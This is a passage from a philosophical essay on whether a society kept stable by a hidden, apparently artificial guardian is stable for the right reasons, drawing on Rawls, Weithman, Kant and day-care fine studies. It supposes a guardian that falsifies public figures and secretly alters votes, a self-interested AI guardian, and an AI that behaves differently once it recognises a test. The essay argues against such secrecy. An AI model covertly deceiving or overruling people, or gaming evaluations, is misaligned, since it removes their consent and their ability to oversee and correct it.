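The contrast between self-maintaining order and enforced order is central to the philosopher Paul Weithman's 2010 book *Why Political Liberalism?*. He calls stability inherent when a just society generally keeps itself in equilibrium and can right itself after a disturbance, and imposed when a power makes people comply regardless of their own reasons. Weithman reads Rawls as claiming that a sense of justice can put citizens in what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. When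 others act justly, a citizen who wants to live justly among just people already does best by acting justly too.

Klosko (2015), in *Rawls, Weithman, and the Stability of Liberal Democracy*, reports that Weithman thinks Rawls answered pessimists, including Augustine and Hobbes, who believed that only coercion could hold a society together. Klosko considers the choice between coercion and willing cooperation a false one, because existing democracies rely on both and have been remarkably stable since 1945. He cites an official estimate that 83.1 percent of tax compliance in the United States in 2006 was voluntary. Estimates from earlier in that decade put the figure at about 78 percent in the United Kingdom, 68 percent in Germany and 62 percent in Italy. Klosko adds that Rawls himself allows coercion in the well-ordered society. Some members may find that a sense of justice isn't good for them,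 and others may still require them to obey.

Weithman replied that Rawls was asking whether a conception of justice is stable, while Klosko was asking whether governments are. Klosko (2015) accepts the distinction in a rejoinder, *Stability*, but denies that it saves the argument. Rawls also says that the scheme of social cooperation must be stable, and he expects citizens' attachment to justice to make it so. That is a claim about how entire populations would behave, and Klosko finds the evidence for it thin. Rawls calls his psychological account speculative, and no society of the kind he describes has existed to test it.

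Klosko's criticism makes it harder to condemn a hidden guardian quickly. If ordinary democracies combine conscience with force, some force in the background does not show that conscience plays no part. We need to know how much of a society's compliance depends on force, which is hard to tell even with a public tax office. People who pay unprompted because they fear an audit presumably count as voluntary payers, as do people who pay from conviction. Researchers can at least compare countries or study what happens after a government cuts its audits, but nobody can do this with a guardian whose existence is unknown.

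### Two societies with perfect records

A perfect compliance record can hide a great deal. Suppose the citizens of two societies decide each year whether to pay a demanding tax. Each government publishes the compliance rate, and everyone expects this year's rate to match the last published figure.

In society A, 20 percent of citizens always comply. The other 80 percent comply if they expect a compliance rate of at least 60 percent. At first everyone complies. Then a scandal lowers compliance to 70 percent for a year. Since 70 percent is still above the threshold, everyone complies again the next year without outside help.

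Suppose instead that a worse scandal lowers compliance to 50 percent. The conditional citizens now expect too little from one another and stop paying, which leaves only the 20 percent who always comply. The society is stuck there, because a published rate of 20 percent gives nobody else a reason to resume paying. A correcting guardian can prevent this by falsely publishing 70 percent instead of 50. The conditional citizens then pay, so actual compliance the next year is 100 percent, and the guardian can publish the true figure and leave.

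In society B, 20 percent of citizens always comply, 30 percent comply if they expect at least 60 percent of citizens to do so, and 50 percent never comply willingly. The guardian either hides the last group's breaches or physically prevents them, so the published compliance rate is always 100 percent. When the guardian stops, the conditional citizens expect full compliance for one more year and so continue to comply, which makes the true rate 50 percent. Once the government publishes that figure, the conditional citizens stop complying, and the rate falls to 20 percent.

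| Situation | Compliance rate citizens expect | Willing compliance that follows |
|---|---|---|
| A, after a fall to 70% | 70% | 100% |
| A, after a fall to 50%, with no guardian | 50% | 20% |
| A, after a fall to 50%, when the guardian publishes 70% | 70% | 100% |
| B, while the guardian hides or prevents breaches | 100% | 50% |
| B, once the guardian has stopped and citizens see the true rate | 50% | 20% |

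In ordinary years, the published rates are 100 percent in both societies. When citizens in A expect full compliance, everyone complies, so the expectation proves correct. When citizens in B expect it, only half comply, which is too few to keep the conditional citizens paying once they find out. The guardian can retire from A as soon as compliance has recovered, but it cannot retire from B unless the citizens change.

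Society A is therefore inherently stable within limits. It can recover unaided from any fall that leaves compliance at 60 percent or more, but it needed outside help to recover from the fall to 50 percent. Society B depends on imposed stability. If the guardian only hides breaches, B lacks even general compliance, because half the population is evading the tax, though each evader may think he is nearly alone.

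The lie in A makes people's main belief true. Citizens who saw the false figure of 70 percent expected enough of their neighbors to pay, and enough did. They still lacked assurance in the full sense, because their confidence came from false evidence. They would have been just as confident if they had lived in B.

A forming guardian could make B more like A by giving the unwilling citizens a sense of justice. If it made a fifth of them conditional compliers, willing compliance could reach exactly 60 percent, and B would hold together until the next small scandal. If it changed all of them, B would become A and could survive the guardian's departure. Forming citizens works better than correcting them if we judge only by a society's ability to repair itself, but that leaves open whether the resulting motives would be the right ones.

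Real people have different thresholds, and they learn about compliance from gossip and experience as well as official figures, so a real collapse might be slower or incomplete. But the basic difference between A and B would remain, because false reassurance can coordinate only people who are willing to cooperate under some conditions.

### When citizens learn that figures can be faked

The guardian's success in A depends on citizens believing the published rate. Suppose that, years after the rescue, they discover that someone once falsified it. Compliance is now 100 percent, and the published rate is accurate, but citizens no longer know whether to believe it and expect the true rate to be only 50 percent. The conditional citizens stop paying, compliance falls to 20 percent, and Society A collapses without any new dishonesty.

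Even citizens who still trust the figures may stop paying. A taxpayer might have good reason to think the current figure is accurate. If she also thinks most other people expect 50 percent, she should predict that they will stop paying and that compliance will fall to 20 percent. She then has a reason to stop as well. An honest announcement might not help, since the citizens have just learned not to trust announcements.

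The secret has therefore made A weaker in one respect. Without a guardian, A could survive any fall that left compliance at 60 percent or more. With one, it can also survive worse falls, but the discovery of a single old lie can make it collapse even from full compliance. The likelihood of this depends on the guardian's skill. A guardian that could never be found out would avoid the danger, but citizens' trust in one another would still depend on their not knowing that the guardian had once falsified the figures.

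The effect of discovery also depends on what citizens learn. If they learned that the guardian had acted only once, and they could independently confirm that everyone now pays, they might still expect more than 60 percent to pay. If they learned instead that a vastly powerful agent was willing to punish tax evaders, even the unwilling half of society B might begin to pay. The guardian would then have become a Hobbesian sovereign, and B's stability would be imposed openly instead of secretly.

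### A guardian that never acts

An idle guardian may seem to have no bearing on stability, since it falsifies no figures and stops no tax evaders. A well-known argument about free will supports this view. In his 1969 paper "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility", the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt imagined that a man named Black wants another man, Jones, to do something. Black is ready to make Jones do it if Jones is about to decide otherwise. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black never intervenes. Jones could not have avoided the act, yet he seems responsible for it, because Black had no influence on what he did.

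Philosophers still argue over whether Jones really had no alternative. But if Frankfurt is right, citizens under an idle guardian deserve full credit for their conduct. They pay their taxes, count votes honestly and accept electoral defeat for their own reasons, even though the guardian would have forced them to do so if necessary.

The same argument can't show that their society is stable. Responsibility for an act depends on why the person did it, but stability depends on what would happen after a disturbance, even if none ever comes. A vase is just as fragile when a guard stands ready to catch it. Two republics might each have a century of honest government under a guardian who never intervenes. If a serious scandal had occurred, citizens of the first would have punished the offenders and restored honest elections, while citizens of the second would have given up on democracy. Citizens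 of both acted equally well, but only the first republic was stable.

A guardian is redundant if the society would recover from normal disturbances without it, and needed otherwise. An idle guardian could be either. A guardian that would not act even to prevent a collapse does not affect the society's stability.

Rawls allows that a stable society may not recover from shocks that are too great, which complicates the distinction. Society A needs a guardian to recover from a fall to 50 percent. If only an invasion or a catastrophic earthquake would cause such a fall, A is still practically stable, and the guardian protects it against extraordinary events. If ordinary corruption scandals cause falls of that size every few years, A is not practically stable, even if few happen to occur during the guardian's watch.

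A shielding guardian fits into this account fairly easily, since it reduces the size or number of shocks but does nothing to help the society recover from them. If it destroys a virus that would have killed half the population, it prevents a shock that no society could be expected to recover from. If it also removed every minor foreign threat, citizens might never find out whether they could meet one together. They might be as willing as ever, but they would have less evidence of it.

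If a hidden guardian never intervenes, a republic's history is the same as it would have been without one. The republic's recovery from several scandals is then good evidence that it doesn't need the guardian. A long period of calm is weaker evidence, because it may only mean that nothing went seriously wrong.

### Assurance in formal models

Societies A and B leave out how citizens reassure one another that they all uphold the same political principles, which mattered a great deal to Rawls in his later work. There he accepted that free citizens would always disagree about religion and philosophy, so he looked for ways that people with different worldviews could give this reassurance. One was a duty of civility, under which citizens debating basic political matters should be ready to give reasons that others can share, such as equal rights. They may also give religious reasons, provided that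 suitable public reasons follow in due course.

Thrasher and Vallier (2013), in *The Fragility of Consensus*, argue that this gives citizens too little assurance. They model the problem as a game between two players, each representing part of the population. If both comply with the principles of justice, each gets a payoff of 4. A player who doesn't comply gets 3 whatever the other does, and a player who complies alone gets 2. Both complying is an equilibrium, and so is neither complying. A player expects to do better by complying only if she thinks the other is more than 50% likely to comply.

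But talk may not raise her estimate enough. Thrasher and Vallier argue that once people may mix religious and public reasons, others will struggle to tell who supports the shared principles. When a speaker defends restrictions on abortion in religious language, for instance, listeners may not know whether he could also give a public argument or rejects the shared principles altogether. Thrasher and Vallier call this problem noise. They also cite the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who showed that talk can destabilize cooperation when speakers give up nothing by talking and people in a large population meet at random.

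Thrasher and Vallier acknowledge that their experimental evidence is less clear. People who can talk before a game generally cooperate more, though the effect shrinks as the number of interactions grows. In some experiments, cooperation broke down quickly once a few players began to pursue their own gain. But players in a laboratory have not grown up together under just institutions. On Weithman's reading of Rawls, civility is also less fragile than it is in the model, because citizens learn about one another over many years and need to offer public reasons only when doubts arise.

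If Thrasher and Vallier are right, loyal citizens could lose confidence in one another merely because they can't recognize one another's loyalty. A guardian could show them the truth, but Thrasher and Vallier offer a different remedy, based on what game theorists call a correlated equilibrium. In this kind of equilibrium, people coordinate by following a signal, such as a traffic light, that each does best to follow as long as the others do. Thrasher and Vallier call a social mechanism that supplies such signals a choreographer, and they think well-ordered societies often contain many choreographers.

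A choreographer can work openly. After the fall to 50 percent in society A, a respected public figure could have asked everyone to resume paying on a certain date. If enough citizens had expected the others to respond, they would all have had reason to pay, without anyone falsifying anything. The guardian's lie would be easier to defend if no public appeal could have succeeded. A public appeal would fail in society B, but a lie would also stop working there once the guardian no longer maintained it.

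Models with only two players can't show how trust spreads through a large population. In *Three Concepts of Political Stability*, Vallier (2017) therefore uses an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many agents respond to one another. He built it in NetLogo and uses it to distinguish durability, balance and immunity. A durable society keeps a high level of trust and cooperation, a balanced one has little short-term fluctuation, and an immune one can resist the effects of members or newcomers who do not comply.

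Society B looks durable and balanced under its guardian because its published rate stays at 100 percent every year. But it has no immunity of its own, since its existing members would bring it down if the guardian let the others see what they were doing. Society A has some immunity, measured by how many citizens could defect before the rest followed. A guardian can directly produce the outward signs of durability and balance, but it can't give B immunity without changing the citizens.

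Weithman has since proposed a weaker kind of equilibrium, which allows for disagreement about justice itself. Rawls eventually conceded that citizens of a well-ordered society might support different liberal conceptions of justice. One citizen might favor a high guaranteed income, and another a lower one with more spending on schooling. All these conceptions protect basic rights, give those rights priority, and ensure that everyone has adequate means to use them. Such a society is stable as long as it stays within this family of conceptions, even if it moves from one to another.

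A Nash equilibrium is too strict a standard here, because each citizen would have to work out her best reply to the exact votes of millions of others, who might compromise or change their minds. Weithman instead uses a concept that the economists Kaushik Basu and Jörgen Weibull introduced in 1991, a set of strategies closed under rational behavior. Suppose every citizen believes that all the others will vote for some liberal conception, without knowing which. If each citizen's best response to this belief is also to vote for a liberal conception, the set of votes for liberal conceptions is closed. Nobody then has sufficient reason to vote otherwise, so the society remains liberal without an outside enforcer.

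The result is conditional, because Weithman shows what would keep such a society liberal but not that actual citizens would have the required preferences. It still gives a clear test of whether a guardian is needed. In the earlier case of a parliamentary majority that voted to disenfranchise a minority, the legislators may have believed that everyone else would vote for equal rights and still preferred to vote against them. If so, the set was not closed, and altering the tally did not close it. If the majority's preferences stay the same, the guardian will have to alter the tally again whenever the bill returns.

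## Whether order under a hidden guardian is a modus vivendi

If legislators keep voting to disenfranchise a minority and fail only because a guardian alters the tally, their country has better laws than they want. Whether such an order is only a modus vivendi depends on how closely it resembles Rawls's main example of one, a treaty between rival states.

### Treaties and shared convictions

Rawls (1987), in *The Idea of an Overlapping Consensus*, describes two states with conflicting interests. Before signing a treaty, each makes sure that neither side would gain by breaking it and that both know this. Each then keeps the treaty out of self-interest, which includes wanting a reputation for keeping treaties. But each remains ready to pursue its goals at the other's expense if conditions change. Rawls thinks that a society united only by its members' interests, or by political bargaining, is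 in the same position. Its unity lasts only as long as those interests happen to converge.

He contrasts this with an overlapping consensus, in which people with different worldviews agree on a political conception of justice, each for moral reasons of their own. His example has three groups of citizens. One belongs to a religion whose account of faith leads to a principle of toleration. Another follows a liberal moral philosophy such as Kant's or John Stuart Mill's. The third relies on no wider doctrine and thinks political values such as equal liberty normally outweigh whatever conflicts with them. All three support the same basic liberties.

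An overlapping consensus differs from a treaty in three ways, which can serve as tests:

- What people agree on is itself a moral conception, and more than a list of authorities to obey.
- They accept it on moral grounds, because of what they believe about society, citizens and the virtues of cooperation.
- They would not withdraw their support if their own group grew stronger and came to dominate.

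Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century failed the last test. Both held that rulers had a duty to uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so either side would have abandoned toleration once it was strong enough.

Rawls gave three conditions for stability for the right reasons in his 1995 "Reply to Habermas", which became the ninth lecture of *Political Liberalism* (2005). First, the most reasonable political conception of justice must effectively regulate society's basic institutions. Second, an overlapping consensus of reasonable worldviews must support that conception, and the people who hold those worldviews must form a lasting majority. Third, when citizens argue about the constitution or basic justice, reasons drawn from the shared conception must nearly always be enough to settle the matter.

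*In Search of a Stable Consensus* (Hédoin, 2023) reconstructs how Rawls thought citizens could reach this position. They first find that political reasons alone support the principles. Rawls calls this justification pro tanto, meaning other considerations could still override it. Each citizen then asks whether she can support the principles in light of everything else she believes. For example, a Catholic might find support for them in her church's teaching on religious freedom. The resulting consensus must also be public to give citizens assurance.

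### Two relationships

If the republic's citizens are just, their relations with one another pass all three tests, even with a guardian in place. The religious citizens in Rawls's example would still respect everyone else's liberties if they grew from a third of the electorate to nine-tenths.

However, a guardian could hide the fact that citizens fail the tests. Imagine a country with two churches, each of which would suppress the other if it won 60 percent of the seats in parliament. A correcting guardian quietly makes sure that neither does, and toleration lasts two centuries. The guardian prevents the shift in power that Rawls worried would make a modus vivendi collapse. The churches are still in the same position as the sixteenth-century faiths, because the test concerns what each would do if it had the power.

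Sala's *Introduction* (2018) to a journal issue on modus vivendi notes that Rawls thought such an arrangement could develop into a moral consensus over time. The guardian might therefore be giving the churches time to become tolerant. But one way each church could learn to trust the other is by seeing it hold back when it could attack, and the guardian ensures that neither ever can.

To assess citizens' relationship with the guardian, we can treat the guardian as a fourth group in Rawls's example. It supports the same conception of justice as everyone else, on moral grounds, and has continued to do so while holding more power than all the other groups combined. It seems to pass the third test better than any human group could.

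Even so, the guardian is not part of an overlapping consensus. The conception the guardian supports gives citizens an equal share of political power, so if the guardian is a member of the society, its own position violates that conception. If it is not, it can't be a party to the consensus. The citizens have affirmed their principles to one another but nothing about the guardian.

### Citizens act from a sense of justice

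The case for calling this order stable for the right reasons begins with citizens' own reasons for complying. A woman who pays her taxes because she thinks they are fair would act differently if she lost her sense of justice. Because the guardian is hidden, she has no beliefs about it that could explain her conduct.

Outside help need not count against the guardian. Rawls includes reasonably favorable administrative, economic and technological conditions among the facts that make democracy possible. Citizens don't create all of these conditions, and a bad enough famine could destroy almost any constitution. The guardian might be another favorable condition, like fertile soil.

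This argument shows that citizens support their institutions for the right reasons, but not that their support keeps those institutions in place. In society B, where half the citizens would never willingly pay a demanding tax, the willing taxpayers are as sincere as anyone, but the tax survives because the guardian deals with the others. A guardian that prevents famines is like fertile soil, which lets farmers feed themselves but leaves the plowing to them. One that makes up for tax evasion does some of the citizens' own work for them.

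### Power holds the order up

The republic may be a modus vivendi in a wide sense, if we judge it by what keeps it going rather than by what moves its citizens. Rawls objected both to the motives of parties to a treaty and to their peace depending on "happenstance and a balance of relative forces". The republic depends on a single force, the guardian, which happens to be benevolent. A sincere love of peace on one side does not save a truce, and the sincerity of some of society B's citizens would not save the republic if the guardian broke down or changed its mind.

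This conclusion stretches Rawls's term. His test concerns shifts of power among the worldviews in a society, and the guardian isn't one of those worldviews in any ordinary sense. The wide sense of the term could also cover far too many societies. Every democracy relies on courts and police, and a small one may also depend on its allies for protection from invasion, but this doesn't turn toleration among its citizens into a truce.

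The wide sense of "modus vivendi" is more useful if it covers only power that makes up for citizens' lack of support for justice. Society B is then a modus vivendi in this sense. Society A, where everyone complies once they expect enough others to, is not, except perhaps in the year when the guardian rescues it with a false figure.

### Nobody has accepted any terms

Alternatively, the order may be neither stable for the right reasons nor a modus vivendi. Parties to a modus vivendi know who the other side is, what each has promised and what each would lose by breaking its promise. Citizens under a hidden guardian know none of this. They can't keep or break its terms, or ask for better ones when they grow stronger.

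In 1598, the Edict of Nantes gave French Protestants limited rights in a Catholic kingdom. They knew what the king had granted, could complain when officials ignored it, and could judge how far to trust him. Louis XIV revoked the edict in 1685, and Rawls would have predicted that kind of ending. But until then, the crown had reason to want the Protestants' agreement. Citizens under a benevolent guardian are much better protected, but nobody has sought their agreement.

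Order under a hidden guardian may be most like order in a nature reserve. Rangers keep poachers out, and the wolves inside live as wolves do, without any treaty with the rangers. Unlike the wolves, however, the citizens could understand a treaty if their guardian offered one.

The order fits neither description, but that doesn't show how serious the missing agreement is. People also depend on the sun for survival and have no agreement with it. Unlike the sun, the guardian is an agent that could have offered terms.

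### How the answer varies with the guardian

A society is stable for the right reasons if it does not need its idle guardian. A society that does need the guardian isn't stable, even if its citizens act for the right reasons. It still isn't a modus vivendi, because the guardian's unused power has not helped to keep order.

A shielding guardian is compatible with stability for the right reasons if it blocks only dangers too great for any society to recover from. The same is nearly true of a correcting guardian that repairs one crisis and then withdraws. But if a correcting guardian makes up for widespread noncompliance every year, its republic is a modus vivendi in the wide sense, because power replaces missing support. The citizens still have no modus vivendi with the guardian in Rawls's sense, because they have not accepted any terms. These descriptions are compatible because the first concerns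 what causes the order and the second concerns whether anyone agreed to it.

A forming guardian's society does especially well on Rawls's tests. Its citizens support a moral conception on moral grounds, and they would keep doing so if their own group became dominant or if the guardian vanished. But it remains doubtful whether those grounds are really theirs, and the tests can't determine this.

### Whether the guardian's own commitment matters

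Two guardians could have identical records but different motives. One protects the republic because it thinks the citizens are owed justice. The other needs human engineers to maintain its hardware, and it has found that just societies produce the most reliable engineers. Once robots can do the maintenance, it will have no reason to protect anyone. Unlike the citizens, this second guardian is like a state that keeps a treaty only while the treaty serves its interests.

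In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) ask whether an AI without conscious experience could act from justice, as the first guardian does, and not merely in accordance with it. They argue that, for Rawls, the problem with strategic compliance is that it is fragile. A strategic agent follows the principles while they serve its interests and defects when circumstances change. An agent that acts from justice is disposed to follow them across the full range of political circumstances, even when it would benefit from defecting. On this account, the agent's feelings are irrelevant. They don't believe that current AI systems have a sense of justice, but they see no reason in principle why a future system could not have one.

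They suggest that an AI's commitment might be easier to test than a human's. Testers could place a system in the majority in some simulated democratic decisions and in the minority in others, and see whether it respected the principles in both. They acknowledge that a system might recognize the test and behave differently. This problem would be especially serious for a guardian, because no test could safely give it real power over a whole society.

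Benevolence alone would not make a guardian's commitment to equal liberty robust in the required way. Rawls doubts that utilitarians can reliably belong to an overlapping consensus, because restricting some people's basic liberties might maximize welfare. Tegmark's happiness-maximizing protector could be sincere and still abandon equal liberty if people would be happier without it.

Acting from justice also requires more than robust compliance. If a guardian would always stop a man from evading his taxes, the man will comply whatever happens, but he isn't acting from a sense of justice. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar can answer that the reliability must come from the agent's own disposition. But one mechanism they propose for AI is internal software that monitors the system and intercepts any action that would violate the principles. This looks a little like a correcting guardian inside the machine,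 and it isn't obvious whether the software would be part of the agent's commitment or a constraint on it.

A committed guardian makes the republic less precarious, but it still gives citizens no terms to accept. Their article also gives a reason to doubt that a fully just guardian would remain hidden. On their reading of Rawls, respecting people means accepting an obligation to justify to them how one uses political power, and someone with a sense of justice recognizes this obligation. A guardian that secretly overrules votes never meets this obligation, however good its unspoken justification. It might have an excuse if disclosure would cause a catastrophe. Otherwise, its secrecy is evidence that its sense of justice is incomplete.

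### If citizens found out

One might supply the missing acceptance by asking what citizens would say if they knew about the guardian. Suppose the guardian reveals itself, proves what it has done and offers to leave. A citizen might still affirm the principles of justice and her country's constitution, and reject the guardian because of them. If anything, her rejection would be evidence that she had meant what she said about political equality. It would not show that her earlier support for the constitution depended on ignorance.

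Other citizens might accept the guardian for the wrong reasons. In society B, people would learn that public services would collapse without help. Many would ask the guardian to stay because they needed it or were afraid to refuse so powerful an agent. They would then have an ordinary modus vivendi with it, in which the parties and terms were known. For the order to be stable for the right reasons, citizens would have to think the guardian's role fair, perhaps because it had protected minorities, and keep thinking so even if they could end that role. This conviction might grow over the years, as Rawls thought could happen with toleration, but only if the guardian's role remained public.

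Predicting that citizens would agree is also a poor substitute for asking them. A surgeon may operate on an unconscious patient on the grounds that she would have agreed, but only because nobody can ask her, whereas the guardian could ask the citizens. Rawls himself relies on a hypothetical agreement in the original position, but he uses it to identify fair principles. Real citizens can examine his reasoning and reject it, but they cannot examine the guardian's prediction, and the guardian is judging its own case.

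The citizens' answer is harder to interpret if the guardian formed their values, since it could have raised them to say yes. But that influence alone can't make their answer worthless, because every society forms its members' values. A woman brought up to care about fairness and independence might reject the guardian for that reason. Much depends on whether her upbringing left the answer open. If the guardian encouraged children to be fair and to question what they heard, their later approval would be some evidence in its favor. If it also taught them to welcome powerful protectors, their approval would show little more than that the teaching had worked. Citizens would have trouble telling which upbringing they had received, because most of their evidence about it would come from the guardian.

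### Acceptance and acceptability

Jürgen Habermas raised a related objection in his 1995 exchange with Rawls, in an essay that also appears in *The Inclusion of the Other*. According to Rouanet's *O Debate Habermas-Rawls de 1995*, Habermas thinks Rawls's account of overlapping consensus confuses acceptance with acceptability. People may in fact accept a principle, but it is acceptable only if there are good enough reasons for it. If an overlapping consensus shows only that different worldviews happen to agree, it may be evidence that a society will hold together, but not that its principles are right.

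A guardian that forms people's beliefs makes this distinction clear, because it can produce as much acceptance as it likes. Rawls thought only the oppressive use of state power could keep a whole society agreed on a single worldview. The guardian might do it without imprisoning anybody, by choosing teachers and books so that everyone grew up a follower of Kant.

The guardian could instead leave the variety of religions intact and nudge each one toward toleration. When a Catholic, a Muslim and an atheist reach the same principles from different premises, their agreement is normally some evidence for those principles, just as three witnesses who have never met are more believable when they agree. But if the guardian steered all three to those principles, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guardian's own judgment, as with witnesses who were all coached by the same person.

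Rawls does not think every kind of acceptance is enough. In the 1987 essay, he defines free and willing agreement as agreement that our considered convictions support on due reflection. He also wants citizens to justify the principles by political reasons before they consider whether various worldviews support them.

These replies are weaker under a forming guardian, which has shaped the convictions citizens reflect on. Habermas's own approach, which tests principles through free argument among everyone they affect, has a similar problem, because the guardian could have influenced which arguments the participants find convincing.

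### Whether the right reasons matter

If citizens live under just laws and always will, it may not matter much why the laws last. G. A. Cohen's view of justice supports this thought. As *Rescuing justice and stability* explains, Cohen considered stability "alien" to justice and thought philosophers should study the two separately. For example, a fair division of water between two villages doesn't become unfair because the villagers are likely to break it next year. On Cohen's view, a guardian could add stability to a just society from outside without affecting how just it is.

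Japa Pallikkathayil (2023), in *The Stability or Fragility of Justice*, argues that Cohen's objections largely fail if we grant Rawls's claim that principles of justice are meant to provide fair terms of cooperation. It then matters whether people can cooperate on those terms. In the irrigation cooperative, when the villagers take too much water, a guardian secretly refills the reservoir, so each village gets the right amount. But the guardian has coordinated the villages without their really cooperating. Someone who cares only about how the water is distributed will think nothing is missing, but for Rawls the villages lack the relationship that the principles were supposed to govern.

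Pallikkathayil then questions the claim about cooperation itself. She draws on Cohen's criticism of Rawls's account of the circumstances of justice, the conditions under which people need principles of justice. One of Rawls's conditions is that people's powers are similar enough that no one can dominate the rest. A guardian plainly doesn't meet this condition. If justice applies only among people who could be partners in cooperation, the guardian may owe citizens kindness but not justice. If it applies more widely, citizens might have claims against the guardian even though it needs nothing from them.

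Other critics accept that a just society should be stable but reject Rawls's demand that citizens support it for shared reasons. Hédoin describes several who prefer a convergence view, on which citizens may endorse the same rules for different reasons. These critics doubt that public reasons can solve the assurance problem in a very diverse society, much as Thrasher and Vallier argued that public talk may fail to reassure loyal citizens. Hédoin thinks citizens could instead get assurance by reasoning from their membership in a common community, but he concedes that this solution is fragile when some people are unreasonable.

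A modus vivendi may also be more stable than Rawls believed. A party that loses an election can have a strong interest in accepting the result if it expects to win another in four years. If such self-interest can sustain a democracy for centuries, Rawls's practical case for stability for the right reasons is weaker. His moral case is unaffected, because citizens who would disenfranchise one another if they could are not treating one another as equals.

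These criticisms do little to support a hidden guardian. A convergence view lets citizens endorse a rule for different reasons, but they must still have reasons to endorse it, and nobody has asked them about a rule that lets an unknown agent overturn their votes. Self-interested parties to a democratic bargain also need to know its terms.

Howard (2013), in *The Fragility of Justice*, allows more support from outside citizens' own sense of justice. He denies that we should modify or abandon a conception of justice because people are unlikely to maintain it freely without serious help. People reason badly and give in to temptation, so he thinks citizens have duties to strengthen themselves against these weaknesses through practices that improve their moral reasoning and make their sense of justice more resilient. His examples are public deliberation, judicial review and criminal punishment.

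Howard's argument removes one objection to guardianship, namely that needing help counts against a society's principles. But on his account, citizens must design and submit to the measures that help them. They could conceivably do this with a guardian if they debated its powers, created it by law and kept the right to dismiss it. A hidden guardian might give them the same protection, but they would have neither designed it nor submitted to it.

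## Whether concealment protects citizens' moral motives

If citizens created a guardian by law and kept the right to dismiss it, they would all know it was there. A defender of hidden guardianship can argue that this knowledge would itself do damage. People who know that a powerful agent is watching may behave well because they fear it or hope to please it. They may also stop trying because they expect it to put things right. On this view, a guardian that wants citizens to act from a sense of justice has to stay hidden. Kant gave a similar argument for why it is good that nobody can prove God exists.

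### The argument from the puppet show

Kant, in *The Critique of Practical Reason*, asks what would happen if people knew for certain that God and eternity existed. He thinks their desires would come first and they would seek the greatest and most lasting happiness. Knowing that God rewards virtue and punishes vice, they would see that they could get this happiness by obeying the moral law. They would stop breaking the law, but most would obey from fear, a few from hope and none from duty. Since Kant thinks actions have moral worth only if people do them from duty, he compares this world to a puppet show in which "everything would gesticulate well, but there would be no life in the figures". In the actual world, people can only guess that God exists, which leaves them room to respect the moral law for its own sake.

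The philosopher of religion John Hick (1922–2012) gave people's ignorance of God a similar role. He called it "epistemic distance", or distance in knowledge. In a passage quoted in peped's *Evaluating Hick's idea of Epistemic Distance* (2020), he suggests that God may allow people "a certain margin of creaturely independence" so that they can be responsible persons. *A Modern Irenaean Theodicy* explains that Hick thinks the world is ambiguous and doesn't force God's existence on anyone, so believing takes effort. According to *An epistemically distant God?*, commentators disagree about whether this distance is meant to protect the freedom to believe in God or the freedom to choose between good and evil. Only the second reading would help someone defend a hidden guardian.

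Applied to a just society, the argument runs as follows:

1. Citizens act from a sense of justice only if they do what is just because it is just.
2. If they knew about a guardian with decisive power, they would expect it to reward justice, punish injustice or repair whatever they neglected.
3. People with such expectations would seldom develop a sense of justice or act from one.
4. A known guardian would therefore leave little room for acting from justice.
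5. Citizens who don't know about a guardian can't fear it, try to please it or rely on it.
6. Without any guardian, just institutions would not survive.
7. Therefore, only a hidden guardian can preserve just institutions and leave citizens free to act from justice.

Without step 6, the argument would support having no guardian at all. Steps 2 and 3 are psychological claims, and some of Kant's readers doubt that step 3 follows even from Kant's own views.

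### Whether duty needs temptation

In *Kant on the 'Wise Adaptation' of Our Cognitive Faculties*, Shaul (2024) reconstructs the reasoning behind step 3. If fear and hope always gave people enough reason to obey, their interests would never conflict with their duty. They would never learn to resist their desires, because they would never need to.

Eric Watkins objects that people can develop an ability they do not need. Children first behave well for rewards and later learn to do right for its own sake. Kant also seems committed to the view that people can always act from duty, whatever else they want. Tyler Paytas and Jens Timmermann reply that people discover this freedom only when duty and self-interest conflict. Paytas cites Kant's example of a man who must either give false testimony or face execution. The man may not know whether he would have the courage to tell the truth, but he recognizes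 that he could.

A known guardian that punished every injustice would give citizens few chances in public life to discover whether they would act justly when injustice would benefit them. An official would have no selfish reason to take a bribe if she knew the guardian would catch her. Ordinary governments miss a great deal, so honest people regularly pass up gains they could have kept. This is why someone can pay taxes from a sense of justice in a country with tax inspectors. This argument is much stronger against a guardian that catches nearly everyone than against visible power in general.

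Even certain punishment might not remove all temptation. Shaul points out that many people who believe in God still act immorally, and that people often sacrifice their long-term interests to a passing desire. On Timmermann's reading of Kant, the fear of divine punishment would outweigh any such desire. A guardian that could not give people eternal happiness or misery could not rely on fear being this strong.

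Kant also allows rewards and threats a place in moral education. He writes that an undeveloped mind may first need the prospect of gain or the fear of loss, but that teachers should introduce the pure moral motive as soon as these "leading-strings" have had some effect. Leading-strings were straps that kept toddlers upright while they learned to walk. A known guardian could follow the same plan by punishing electoral fraud for a generation and then announcing that the punishments would end. Whether better motives would have developed by then is partly an empirical question.

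### What fines did to late parents

Economists have studied whether visible control weakens people's willingness to do the right thing. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) observed ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks. When parents came after the four o'clock pickup time, a teacher had to wait with their children. After four weeks, six randomly selected centers introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. The fine ended after week 16. The other four centers never had one.

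The averages below come from the results for each center.

| Period | Late arrivals per week, six centers with the fine | Late arrivals per week, four centers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

The fine seems to have doubled lateness, and ending it did not reverse the increase. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may at first have seen the teacher's patience as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and then come to see it as a service they could buy. Alternatively, they may have worried that a center would expel their child if they were late too often, until they inferred from the fine that nothing worse would happen. Only the first explanation involves a moral motive, since on the second the parents were selfish all along. Gneezy and Rustichini could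 not tell from their data which explanation was right.

In *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005) repeated the test at ten centers over 18 weeks, this time with data on individual families. Lateness rose again and did not fall when the fine ended. The increase was larger in families that had often been late before the fine, so the fine probably did not mainly affect the most conscientious parents.

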